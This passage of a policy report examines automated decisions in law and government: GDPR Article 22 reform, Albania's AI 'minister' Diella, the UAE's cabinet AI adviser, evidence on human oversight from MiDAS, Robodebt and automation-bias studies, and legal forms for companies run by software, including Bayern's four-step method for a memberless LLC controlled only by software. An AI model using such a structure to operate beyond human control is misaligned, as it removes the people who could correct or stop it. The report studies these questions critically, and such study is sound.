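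Data protection law does not give British public bodies new powers, so a council that lacks the authority to let software decide housing applications cannot get it from that law.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data. The revised Article 22 would list when automated decisions are allowed, and a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Regulators currently read "necessary" narrowly, so a bank with loan officers may struggle to show that it needs software to decide.

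AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. The member states seem to have listened, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text omitted the change to Article 22.

The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, after which negotiations can begin. The change to Article 22 could still return in those talks. Until the two sides agree on a new text, the existing rule and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

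### Diella, the minister who was not a minister

In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the cabinet member who would oversee public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", Tirana Times (2025) reported.

The legal basis for Diella's role was two presidential decrees. The first, dated 12 September, appointed Rama as prime minister and made him directly responsible for Diella, and the second, dated 15 September, appointed the rest of the government. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* describes the second decree as creating a virtual ministry alongside 16 ordinary ones. No Albanian law provided for a virtual minister, whereas Samruk-Kazyna elected SKAI to a seat that already existed.

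Diella could not answer to parliament or be sued, so Rama answered for it. The strength of this safeguard depended on who could hold Rama to account, and his party had a majority in parliament. BiEPAG (2025), a group of Balkan policy researchers, argued that there was reason to doubt Rama's promises of transparency because Albania had come to resemble a one-party state with nearly all its institutions captured.

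Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or in statute. They said this interfered with the powers of other institutions and bypassed the safeguards for appointing ministers. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, which excludes software.

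The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the court first said that the use of AI cannot change who holds public power or who is accountable for it, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace such powers. This principle, which the court derived from the rule of law and the principle of legality, favours the opposition.

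The opposition lost because the court found that it had no jurisdiction, after considering three possible grounds:

- It can review general rules made by public bodies, but the passages about Diella affected only the prime minister and set no general rule.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state institutions, but the 39 members were not a party to such a dispute or directly harmed by one.
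- It can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella did not hold one.

According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court's full reasons, published on 9 November, described Diella as a program without legal capacity, which officials use as an instrument for processing data in procurement. The rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it because it is not a person. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own.

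The opposition therefore lost the case even though the court accepted most of its argument. Its best point was that a program cannot be a minister, and the court relied on that point to find that there was no appointment to review. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional. Their result is more satisfying, because a decree that refers to a minister who does not legally exist can mislead the public about who is in charge. But under the majority's reasoning, the title has almost no legal effect.

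A company that loses a tender could use the ruling if Diella chose the winner and no authorised official adopted the choice. It could cite the court's principle to argue that nobody with the power to award the contract had done so. It would presumably take that claim to the administrative courts, where the limits on the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction would not matter. If an official chose the winner after reading Diella's analysis, the company would have to find some ordinary fault in the decision.

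Diella already faces a different challenge there from the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses. Bisha has sued the government and Rama in Tirana's Administrative Court, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026) and Tirana Times. She says her contract covered only a digital assistant on the government's online services portal, and she wants the court to suspend Diella until it rules. Her claim concerns her rights over her image, so it would not settle what powers an AI minister can have.

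### An adviser in the Emirates' cabinet

The United Arab Emirates chose a more cautious title for its "National Artificial Intelligence System". In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that the system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports that the system was meant to support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice.

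An AI system that is only an advisory member of the cabinet raises few of the problems that Diella did. The UAE's constitution requires the cabinet to decide by majority, so a system without a vote cannot change the result. The system also has none of the powers of an office, so its eligibility for office is not an issue.

The plan seems to have gone ahead in stages. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system has served as an advisory member of federal boards since January 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* records that the cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor" on 2 September. The announcement doesn't mention the advisory membership promised for January, so the new system may be the cabinet's version of that role or a separate project.

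The Cabinet AI Advisor consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and draft laws, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and make recommendations based on an approved set of sources. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, adds that the system will work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. The government has not published figures on how often ministers follow the recommendations.

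At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system that could matter more. The Dubai Media Office describes it as a way to issue cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", with support from AI agents, so that work continues and decisions come quickly. If ministers still vote and the software only drafts and circulates the text, the AI remains an adviser, but if a decision can take effect before ministers approve it, the system is making binding automated decisions, whatever its title. The announcement does not specify which decisions the system covers or who has to approve them.

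## Do human overseers catch an automated system's mistakes?

Rules that give a human the final say over an AI system assume that the human will notice when the system is wrong, but the evidence for this is weak. People often accept wrong advice, and the advice they reject is often correct. Some reviewers do catch errors, though, and research gives a fair idea of what helps them.

### Green's case against human oversight

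In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, mostly laws and bills, on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others let an algorithm advise but leave the decision to an official. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it and also weighs other information.

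Green found little evidence that requiring human oversight protects people. An agency can get around a ban on wholly automated decisions by having someone approve everything, though the SCHUFA ruling has since made that harder in the EU. Letting people override the system does not reliably help either. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode a tool's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Explanations of a system's output, a popular remedy, sometimes made people trust the system more when it was wrong.

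Green also argues that these policies do harm. Officials who expect a human to check each decision feel safer adopting a flawed system, and when it fails, the blame falls on a caseworker instead of the people who chose it. He would require agencies to publish a written justification for each system, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Some of the evidence Green cites does not support his view. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of a risk tool's errors. They could compare the tool's score with other information, such as what the caller had told them.

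### MiDAS: nobody looked

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money when it adopted the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS automatically classified people's benefit claims as fraudulent and added large penalties. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the system also searched claims going back six years.

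Michigan's automated unemployment system flagged 53,633 cases for fraud. The state later re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

That famous figure covers less than half of the cases. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further review of about 28,000 cases. By May 2017 the agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed and confirmed the rest. If it reversed the same share of the remaining cases, about 34,000 of some 50,000 fraud findings, or two in three, were wrong.

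Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained show that MiDAS had trouble importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed, as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* explains. A clerk who read each file before the accusation went out might have noticed the missing information and stepped in, but the agency let the system issue its findings without human review. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged its failure to have a human double-check the findings.

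The later reviews are evidence in favour of human oversight. Once the agency told people to look for mistakes, they found more than 20,000 in the first batch.

Michigan announced $20.8 million in refunds, but House Democrats complained that families had already lost homes or gone bankrupt, according to Michigan Building Trades. In October 2022, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement of a separate class action, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. The settlement covered people whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. About 40,000 people had been accused, but the lawyers' list of eligible claimants had only about 8,100 names, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. An equal split among those claimants would give each about $2,470 before legal fees.

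### Robodebt: people knew

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, although government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before it began. The software estimated a person's fortnightly earnings by spreading the income in their tax records evenly over a period, then compared the estimate with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while she was on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 in that period. If she could not explain the difference, perhaps because she no longer had her payslips, the government recorded a debt. It could then deduct money from her benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

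The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. No debt based only on averaging had a proper legal basis, so an error rate would make little sense here.

Officials and ministers had several chances to prevent this. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015, two ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The proposal was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. After the scheme started, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging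 as a basis for debts, but each ruling applied to only one person's case, and the department kept using averaging in the others.

A case officer who checked the Robodebt software's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, because the software was doing the calculation its designers wanted. Only someone with the power to end the scheme could have fixed the problem. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

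Green's proposal fits this case better than a rule about reviewers does. The Cabinet proposal was a written justification, but it was false. Green's requirement to publish the justification would have helped, because any welfare lawyer could then have pointed out the problem.

The government paid about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. Documents revealed through the Royal Commission led to a second, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. It totals A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People from whom the government recovered money can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or apply for an individual assessment, which can include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expects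 to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028.

### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Experiments can test what happens when a reviewer looks at each case and is free to disagree, which MiDAS and Robodebt don't show. Some of these experiments found severe automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

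| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures may not carry over to a real clinic, where doctors would use an actual product.

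Other medical studies have similar findings. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, though they may also benefit most from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains.

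The evidence as a whole is less bleak. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent, although the mammogram study is an exception.

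The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check. If so, the results for online workers may still apply to many offices. A loan officer with 200 files to clear by five is an expert doing a real job, but her incentives are close to those of someone paid by the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

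### Following the advice one likes

Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

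This selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place soon after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm had discriminated against families, and the two researchers suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to the problem.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to return, then trained models to predict who would do well. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more money if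 they chose well.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often. Those without AI slightly favoured women, and the fair model removed that preference. Those using the generic model made choices that disadvantaged women and Italians. The warning evidently did not prevent this, which suggests that the warnings Wisconsin's Supreme Court ordered for COMPAS scores may not work either.

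Yet the professionals did not follow either model very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals' own preferences for men or women, Germans or Italians, influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

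This result undermines the rate of agreement as an easy test of oversight. Regulators and courts tend to be suspicious when staff nearly always agree with a system, but these professionals constantly disagreed with theirs, and its bias still affected the final decisions.

University of Washington researchers found that people copied the bias in AI hiring recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants picked three of five candidates to interview, with simulated recommendations that sometimes favoured one race. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand reduced the bias in their choices by 13%. People may have relied so heavily on the recommendations because the qualified candidates had equal credentials.

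### When review removes one error in fifty

Suppose a bank's system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, which takes her 50 hours at three minutes per file. She corrects 20 of the 50 mistakes but also reverses 19 of the 950 correct decisions. The total number of mistakes falls only from 50 to 49, because she missed 30 and introduced 19.

The reviewer overruled the system 39 times, so she was not simply approving its decisions, and slightly more than half of those reversals were right. She also left 98% of the system's correct decisions alone. But the system made 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so wrongly reversing even 2% of the correct ones cancelled out most of the benefit of the errors she fixed.

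How useful the overseer is depends on how accurate the system is. The table assumes that, at every level of accuracy, she catches 40% of the system's mistakes and wrongly reverses 2% of its correct decisions.

| System's mistakes in 1,000 | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she reverses | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

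She prevents 64 mistakes with the worst system, but with the best one she more than doubles the number of mistakes, and the bank would do better without her. In practice she might also become less alert as mistakes became rarer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system that was usually right, and found that it was hard to help them judge better.

Counting mistakes treats them as equally bad, which they often are not. If her 20 corrections cleared people of fraud and her 19 errors each let someone keep a small overpayment, the review was well worth 50 hours. An agency can limit the harm from reviewers' errors by letting them cancel accusations but not make them. A reviewer with only that power would have been valuable in Michigan even if she was often wrong.

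### What makes review work?

Reviewers need enough time for each case, and an organisation with a fixed number of staff can give them more only by sending them fewer cases. It makes sense to send them the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as refusals and large sums, and some chosen at random, because a system can also be wrong about cases that look routine.

Reviewers also need information that did not come from the system. A reviewer in Michigan who saw only the data that MiDAS had managed to import might well have agreed with it, whereas one call to the employer could have settled the matter. Explanations of a system's decisions have mixed results for the same reason. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reviewer who reads "Refused because her payslips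 show €2,200 a month" can check the payslips, but "Refused because of a risk score of 0.81" gives the reviewer nothing to check. The problem is growing with frontier AI models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening.

Reviewers can also make their own decision before they see the system's, another method that *Trusting the Tool* lists for reducing overreliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification task with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then switch. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Those rates are far below the radiologists', though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Reviewers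 who decide first have to do the whole job themselves, so a bank might require this for one file in 20.

Reviewers with formal authority to overrule a system may not use it if disagreeing is against their interests. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even where these clashed with their own idea of fairness. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that people can also avoid blame by following the computer. A manager who wants honest review should not measure reviewers by how many files they close, and should ask for reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they overrule it, because otherwise agreeing will always be less work.

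The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted guidance on when to override. Feedback is particularly hard to get in lending, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and treat any losses as the cost of the information.

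The most direct way to find out whether a reviewer catches mistakes is to plant some. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. The bank could add 20 invented applications with known errors to the reviewer's queue, along with a larger number that the system had decided correctly, to see how many correct decisions she reverses. If she catches eight of the 20, her true detection rate is probably between 22% and 61%, so the bank would need several rounds before drawing any conclusions about her. The radiologists' first ten suggestions were all correct, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later. The bank should therefore plant some errors in the reviewer's first week.

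Planted errors test whether reviewers apply the rules correctly. They would not have exposed Robodebt, because whoever wrote the test would have used the same unlawful rule to mark the answers. To catch that kind of mistake, someone who can stop the whole system has to see the results of appeals and act when appeals against the same method keep succeeding. The Australian government had those results for years before it ended Robodebt.

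## Could a company lawfully run with no human in charge?

A company with no human in charge would have nobody to read the appeals or stop the system. No country clearly allows such a company today. However, an American law professor has described how existing law might permit one, and in May 2026 Argentina's government proposed a law that newspapers said could allow companies without humans.

### The company whose last member leaves

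In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern described how a company could run with no human in charge under American law. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners ("members") do not have to pay its debts. An LLC needs no board, so it can avoid the rule that directors must be natural persons. The members also write most of the company's internal rules, in an operating agreement.

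The method has four steps:

1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers the software to the company, along with some money.
4. She resigns as a member, and nobody replaces her.

The company is still a legal person, but only the software decides what the company does. The software does not become a legal person itself, so the state laws against AI personhood may not prevent this arrangement.

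The last step is the most doubtful. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change most of the Act's rules, including this one, so the founder could provide that the company continues without members. As a fallback, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so that both would have a member without any human being a member of either.

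### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept his argument. The Act's wording gives Scherer's side some support, because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of all the members, and it is hard to see what is left of that agreement when there are no members. Bayern's side can reply that the agreement also binds the company, which still exists.

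A better objection is that the 90-day rule is meant to give people time to find a new member when, for example, a sole owner dies. It would be odd to read it as permission for a company to carry on forever without an owner. Delaware's statute is also written on the assumption that somebody will step in, by default within 90 days.

No court seems to have ruled on a company like this. The version with two LLCs is harder to reject on the wording of the law alone, but a judge could still treat whoever maintains the software as the person in control. In practice, American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it, so a memberless company might have to use cryptocurrency or find someone to act as a front.

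### Would governments compete for these companies?

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reading of the law in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He expected companies run by algorithms to be most successful at crime, because nobody in them could go to prison. He also doubted that any government could stop them, because governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move their registration elsewhere, and states and countries compete for the fees and business that registrations bring. Since American states normally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs, one permissive state could be enough to let such companies operate across the country.

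The first of these reasons is partly out of date. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) cites newer American and European rules that require companies to disclose the people who really own or control them. But the American rules have been much weaker since March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

LoPucki's point about competition fits what Argentina has done. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), Milei's government wants AI ventures that would rather not have a regulator or a human board to choose Argentina. A permissive country can create such a company, but other countries can still refuse it a bank account, a licence or access to their customers. They have more power over these than over the company's internal rules.

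### Wyoming and the Ooki DAO

Wyoming tried a milder version in 2021, when it passed the first American law specifically for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Its token holders usually vote on changes. A DAO can register in Wyoming as a limited liability company, which protects its members from its debts.

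The 2021 law let a DAO choose to be "algorithmically managed", which put its smart contracts (programs that carry out transactions automatically) in charge. This was allowed only if somebody could update those programs. The DAO also needed at least one member, and an agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers. In 2022 the legislature dropped the separate algorithmic category, so management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts. Wyoming's law therefore gives software a role in management but does not provide for a company without members.

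A group that never registers can still be sued, as the Ooki DAO was. Its founders had run a cryptocurrency trading platform through an ordinary LLC. In August 2021 they handed control to token holders, and one founder explained that nobody would then be able to comply with regulators' demands. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, fined the founders and their company $250,000 and sued the DAO.

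The CFTC delivered the court papers through the website's help chat and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this and held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which the CFTC could sue. Nobody appeared to defend it. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered the closure of its website.

Customers of the same platform brought a separate case after hackers stole about $55 million in November 2021. In March 2023 another federal court in California let them argue that the DAO was a general partnership and that the token holders were partners. Each partner in a general partnership is liable for all its debts. The founders had tried to leave regulators with nobody to pursue, but by not registering the DAO they may have made hundreds of people personally liable.

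### What Argentina proposed

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), to replace the companies law in force since 1972. The bill covers far more than AI. According to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, it would also abolish several old types of partnership and let any type of company have a single owner.

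Article 14 of the draft creates the "automated company", a company of any type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause.

An automated company would have no staff but would still need a human in charge. Article 88 requires every company to have at least one administrator, who may be a human or a legal person. Under Article 92, a legal person serving as administrator must appoint one human to do the job permanently, and a DAO cannot be an administrator. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make decisions, but they remain liable and must configure the system and supervise its results.

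The Next Web reported that the bill made human shareholders optional and would allow a company with no shareholders at all. Human shareholders are optional in the sense that one company can own another. But the text does not support the claim that a company could have no shareholders, since Article 1 requires "one or more persons" to form a company and contribute to it.

A lawyer could try to use two provisions of the draft to weaken the duty to supervise AI. Article 2 lets a company's articles change any rule that is not mandatory, and it requires courts to read mandatory rules narrowly. Article 256 lets simplified companies, a type meant to be quick to set up, waive certain duties that administrators owe to the company. The attempt might fail because Article 102 appears to be mandatory, but one extra sentence in the bill would settle the question.

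Articles 258 to 265 of the draft would make DAOs a separate type of company. The rules that run a DAO, which the draft calls its protocol, could make decisions and distribute profits automatically. A DAO would still need at least one human as its legal representative, and if anti-money-laundering registration applied to it, one of its representatives would have to be the compliance officer. It would also need a way to link every token to an identified holder, so its token holders could not be anonymous as Ooki's members were.

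A "promoter" would sign the founding document and set the DAO up. Article 262 makes the promoter liable for the obligations involved in setting up and registering the DAO, but only until registration is complete. The Next Web describes this liability as unlimited, but it would not cover anything the DAO bought after registration.

### How the bill changed in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, presented the bill to senators on 24 June with two other officials (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). He told them there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The critics' concerns included liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la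 puerta a empresas con IA*).

Lawyers had already asked how to attribute intention and liability, and how to prove anything, when a business has no human operators. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) called this the most delicate point. Suppose a customer claims that an automated company deceived her. With an ordinary company, her lawyer could question the employee who wrote the advertisement. With an automated company, the lawyer would have only the system's records, and neither Article 14 nor Article 102 of the draft has a special rule about keeping them.

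The committee then paused its work until 11 August. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) reports that Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, clashed with Nissen, a company lawyer, when the hearings resumed. By 20 August she had announced new wording. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), it would require a human or legal person to be responsible for an automated company, and its administrators to include at least one legal person competent to control its systems. El Día concluded that this would rule out a company with no human participation.

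The change looks smaller compared with the May draft, which already required a human or legal person as administrator. It adds that somebody must be competent to control the systems, which is useful because an administrator who does not understand a system cannot supervise it. Bullrich also spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but a requirement that a legal person can meet would guarantee a human only if the final law keeps Article 92 or a similar provision.

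On 20 August the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee, with weeks of debate ahead. There is no sign that either chamber had approved it by early December 2026, so the 1972 law still applies. If Congress passed the bill now, it would take effect 180 days after publication. The provinces, which run their own company registers, may also oppose it. The Corrientes provincial senate asked the country's senators to protect provincial powers in its *Resolución Nº 14*.

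A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also recognise automated companies and DAOs. It would keep and modernise the 1972 law, and its title refers to "human responsibility".

### Who would be the legal person?

Under the Argentine draft bill, a company run by AI owns its money and owes its debts, as companies already do. The AI has no rights or duties, and the administrators can replace it. In much of the international argument about the bill, people confused this kind of company with an AI system that is itself a legal person.

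The difference matters if somebody deletes or copies the software. If an AI system owed $50,000 in its own name and its operator started a second copy, a court would have to decide whether the copy also owed the money. If the company owed the money instead, it would still owe it whatever software it used next.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web. This is a good argument against making AI a legal person, but a much weaker one against the Argentine bill, which gives AI agents no legal standing.

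### Who pays for the chairs?

Suppose the chair manufacturer sells 500 chairs for $50,000, on credit, to a buyer that uses AI to make all its purchases. The buyer then fails with only $8,000 left. The manufacturer can take the $8,000 in each case below, but its chance of recovering the other $42,000 depends on the buyer's legal form.

| The buyer | Who might owe the other $42,000 |
|---|---|
| A human trading in her own name | She does, and the manufacturer can claim against almost everything she owns |
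| An ordinary limited company, or a Wyoming DAO LLC | Nobody, unless a director, manager or owner did something wrong |
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Nobody, except perhaps the founder if she took money out improperly |
| An unregistered DAO | Possibly any member, if a court treats it as a partnership |
| An Argentine automated company | An administrator whose fault in running or supervising it caused the loss |
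| An Argentine DAO | Its human representative, but only for intentional harm, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the articles or instructions |

According to The Next Web, Milei argues that a defined legal category makes AI-run businesses easier to regulate because regulators have a named structure to deal with. He is right that this would help the manufacturer find its debtor. The manufacturer would see the word "Automatizada" as a warning before it gave credit, and it could use a register to find out where to send the claim. If the debtor were an anonymous DAO, the manufacturer might win in court and never learn who the members were.

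But registration does not add to the $8,000, and it removes the claim the manufacturer might have had against the members of an unregistered DAO. The argument also assumes that AI-run businesses would otherwise operate unregistered. An Argentine entrepreneur can already register an ordinary company and let software run most of it, so much of the benefit comes from the label and the duty to supervise. Both could be added to existing company law without a new category.

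The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates a gap in liability. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company had burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the company built where Jayakarta had stood.

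The manufacturer would usually lose the same $42,000 if humans had run the company, so the loss does not prove Harari right. Limited liability causes that loss, and the law accepts it to encourage people to start businesses. Harari's argument is stronger about what happens before the order, where the problem is deterrence, as it is with AI personhood. A human director who orders chairs knowing that the company cannot pay risks personal liability and prison, but in a memberless LLC nobody faces that risk.

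The Argentine draft mostly resolves this objection for automated companies. If the accounts showed for weeks that the company could not pay and the administrator never checked them, the manufacturer would have a reasonable claim against the administrator. Article 101 applies the same duties to anyone who regularly manages a company without holding the title, so the real manager could not easily escape liability by appointing a front man with no money.

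Harari's objection still has some force against the draft's DAOs, because a representative who was merely careless would not have to pay and the promoter would no longer be involved. The simplest improvement would be to give the representative the same duty to supervise that an administrator has.

The manufacturer can protect itself by asking for payment in advance, but a cyclist injured by an automated company's delivery robot has no such option. The draft also lets shareholders choose the company's capital freely, so it may have too little to pay damages. Compulsory insurance would help injured strangers more than a named defendant or a supervisor with modest savings.

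### A human above the company

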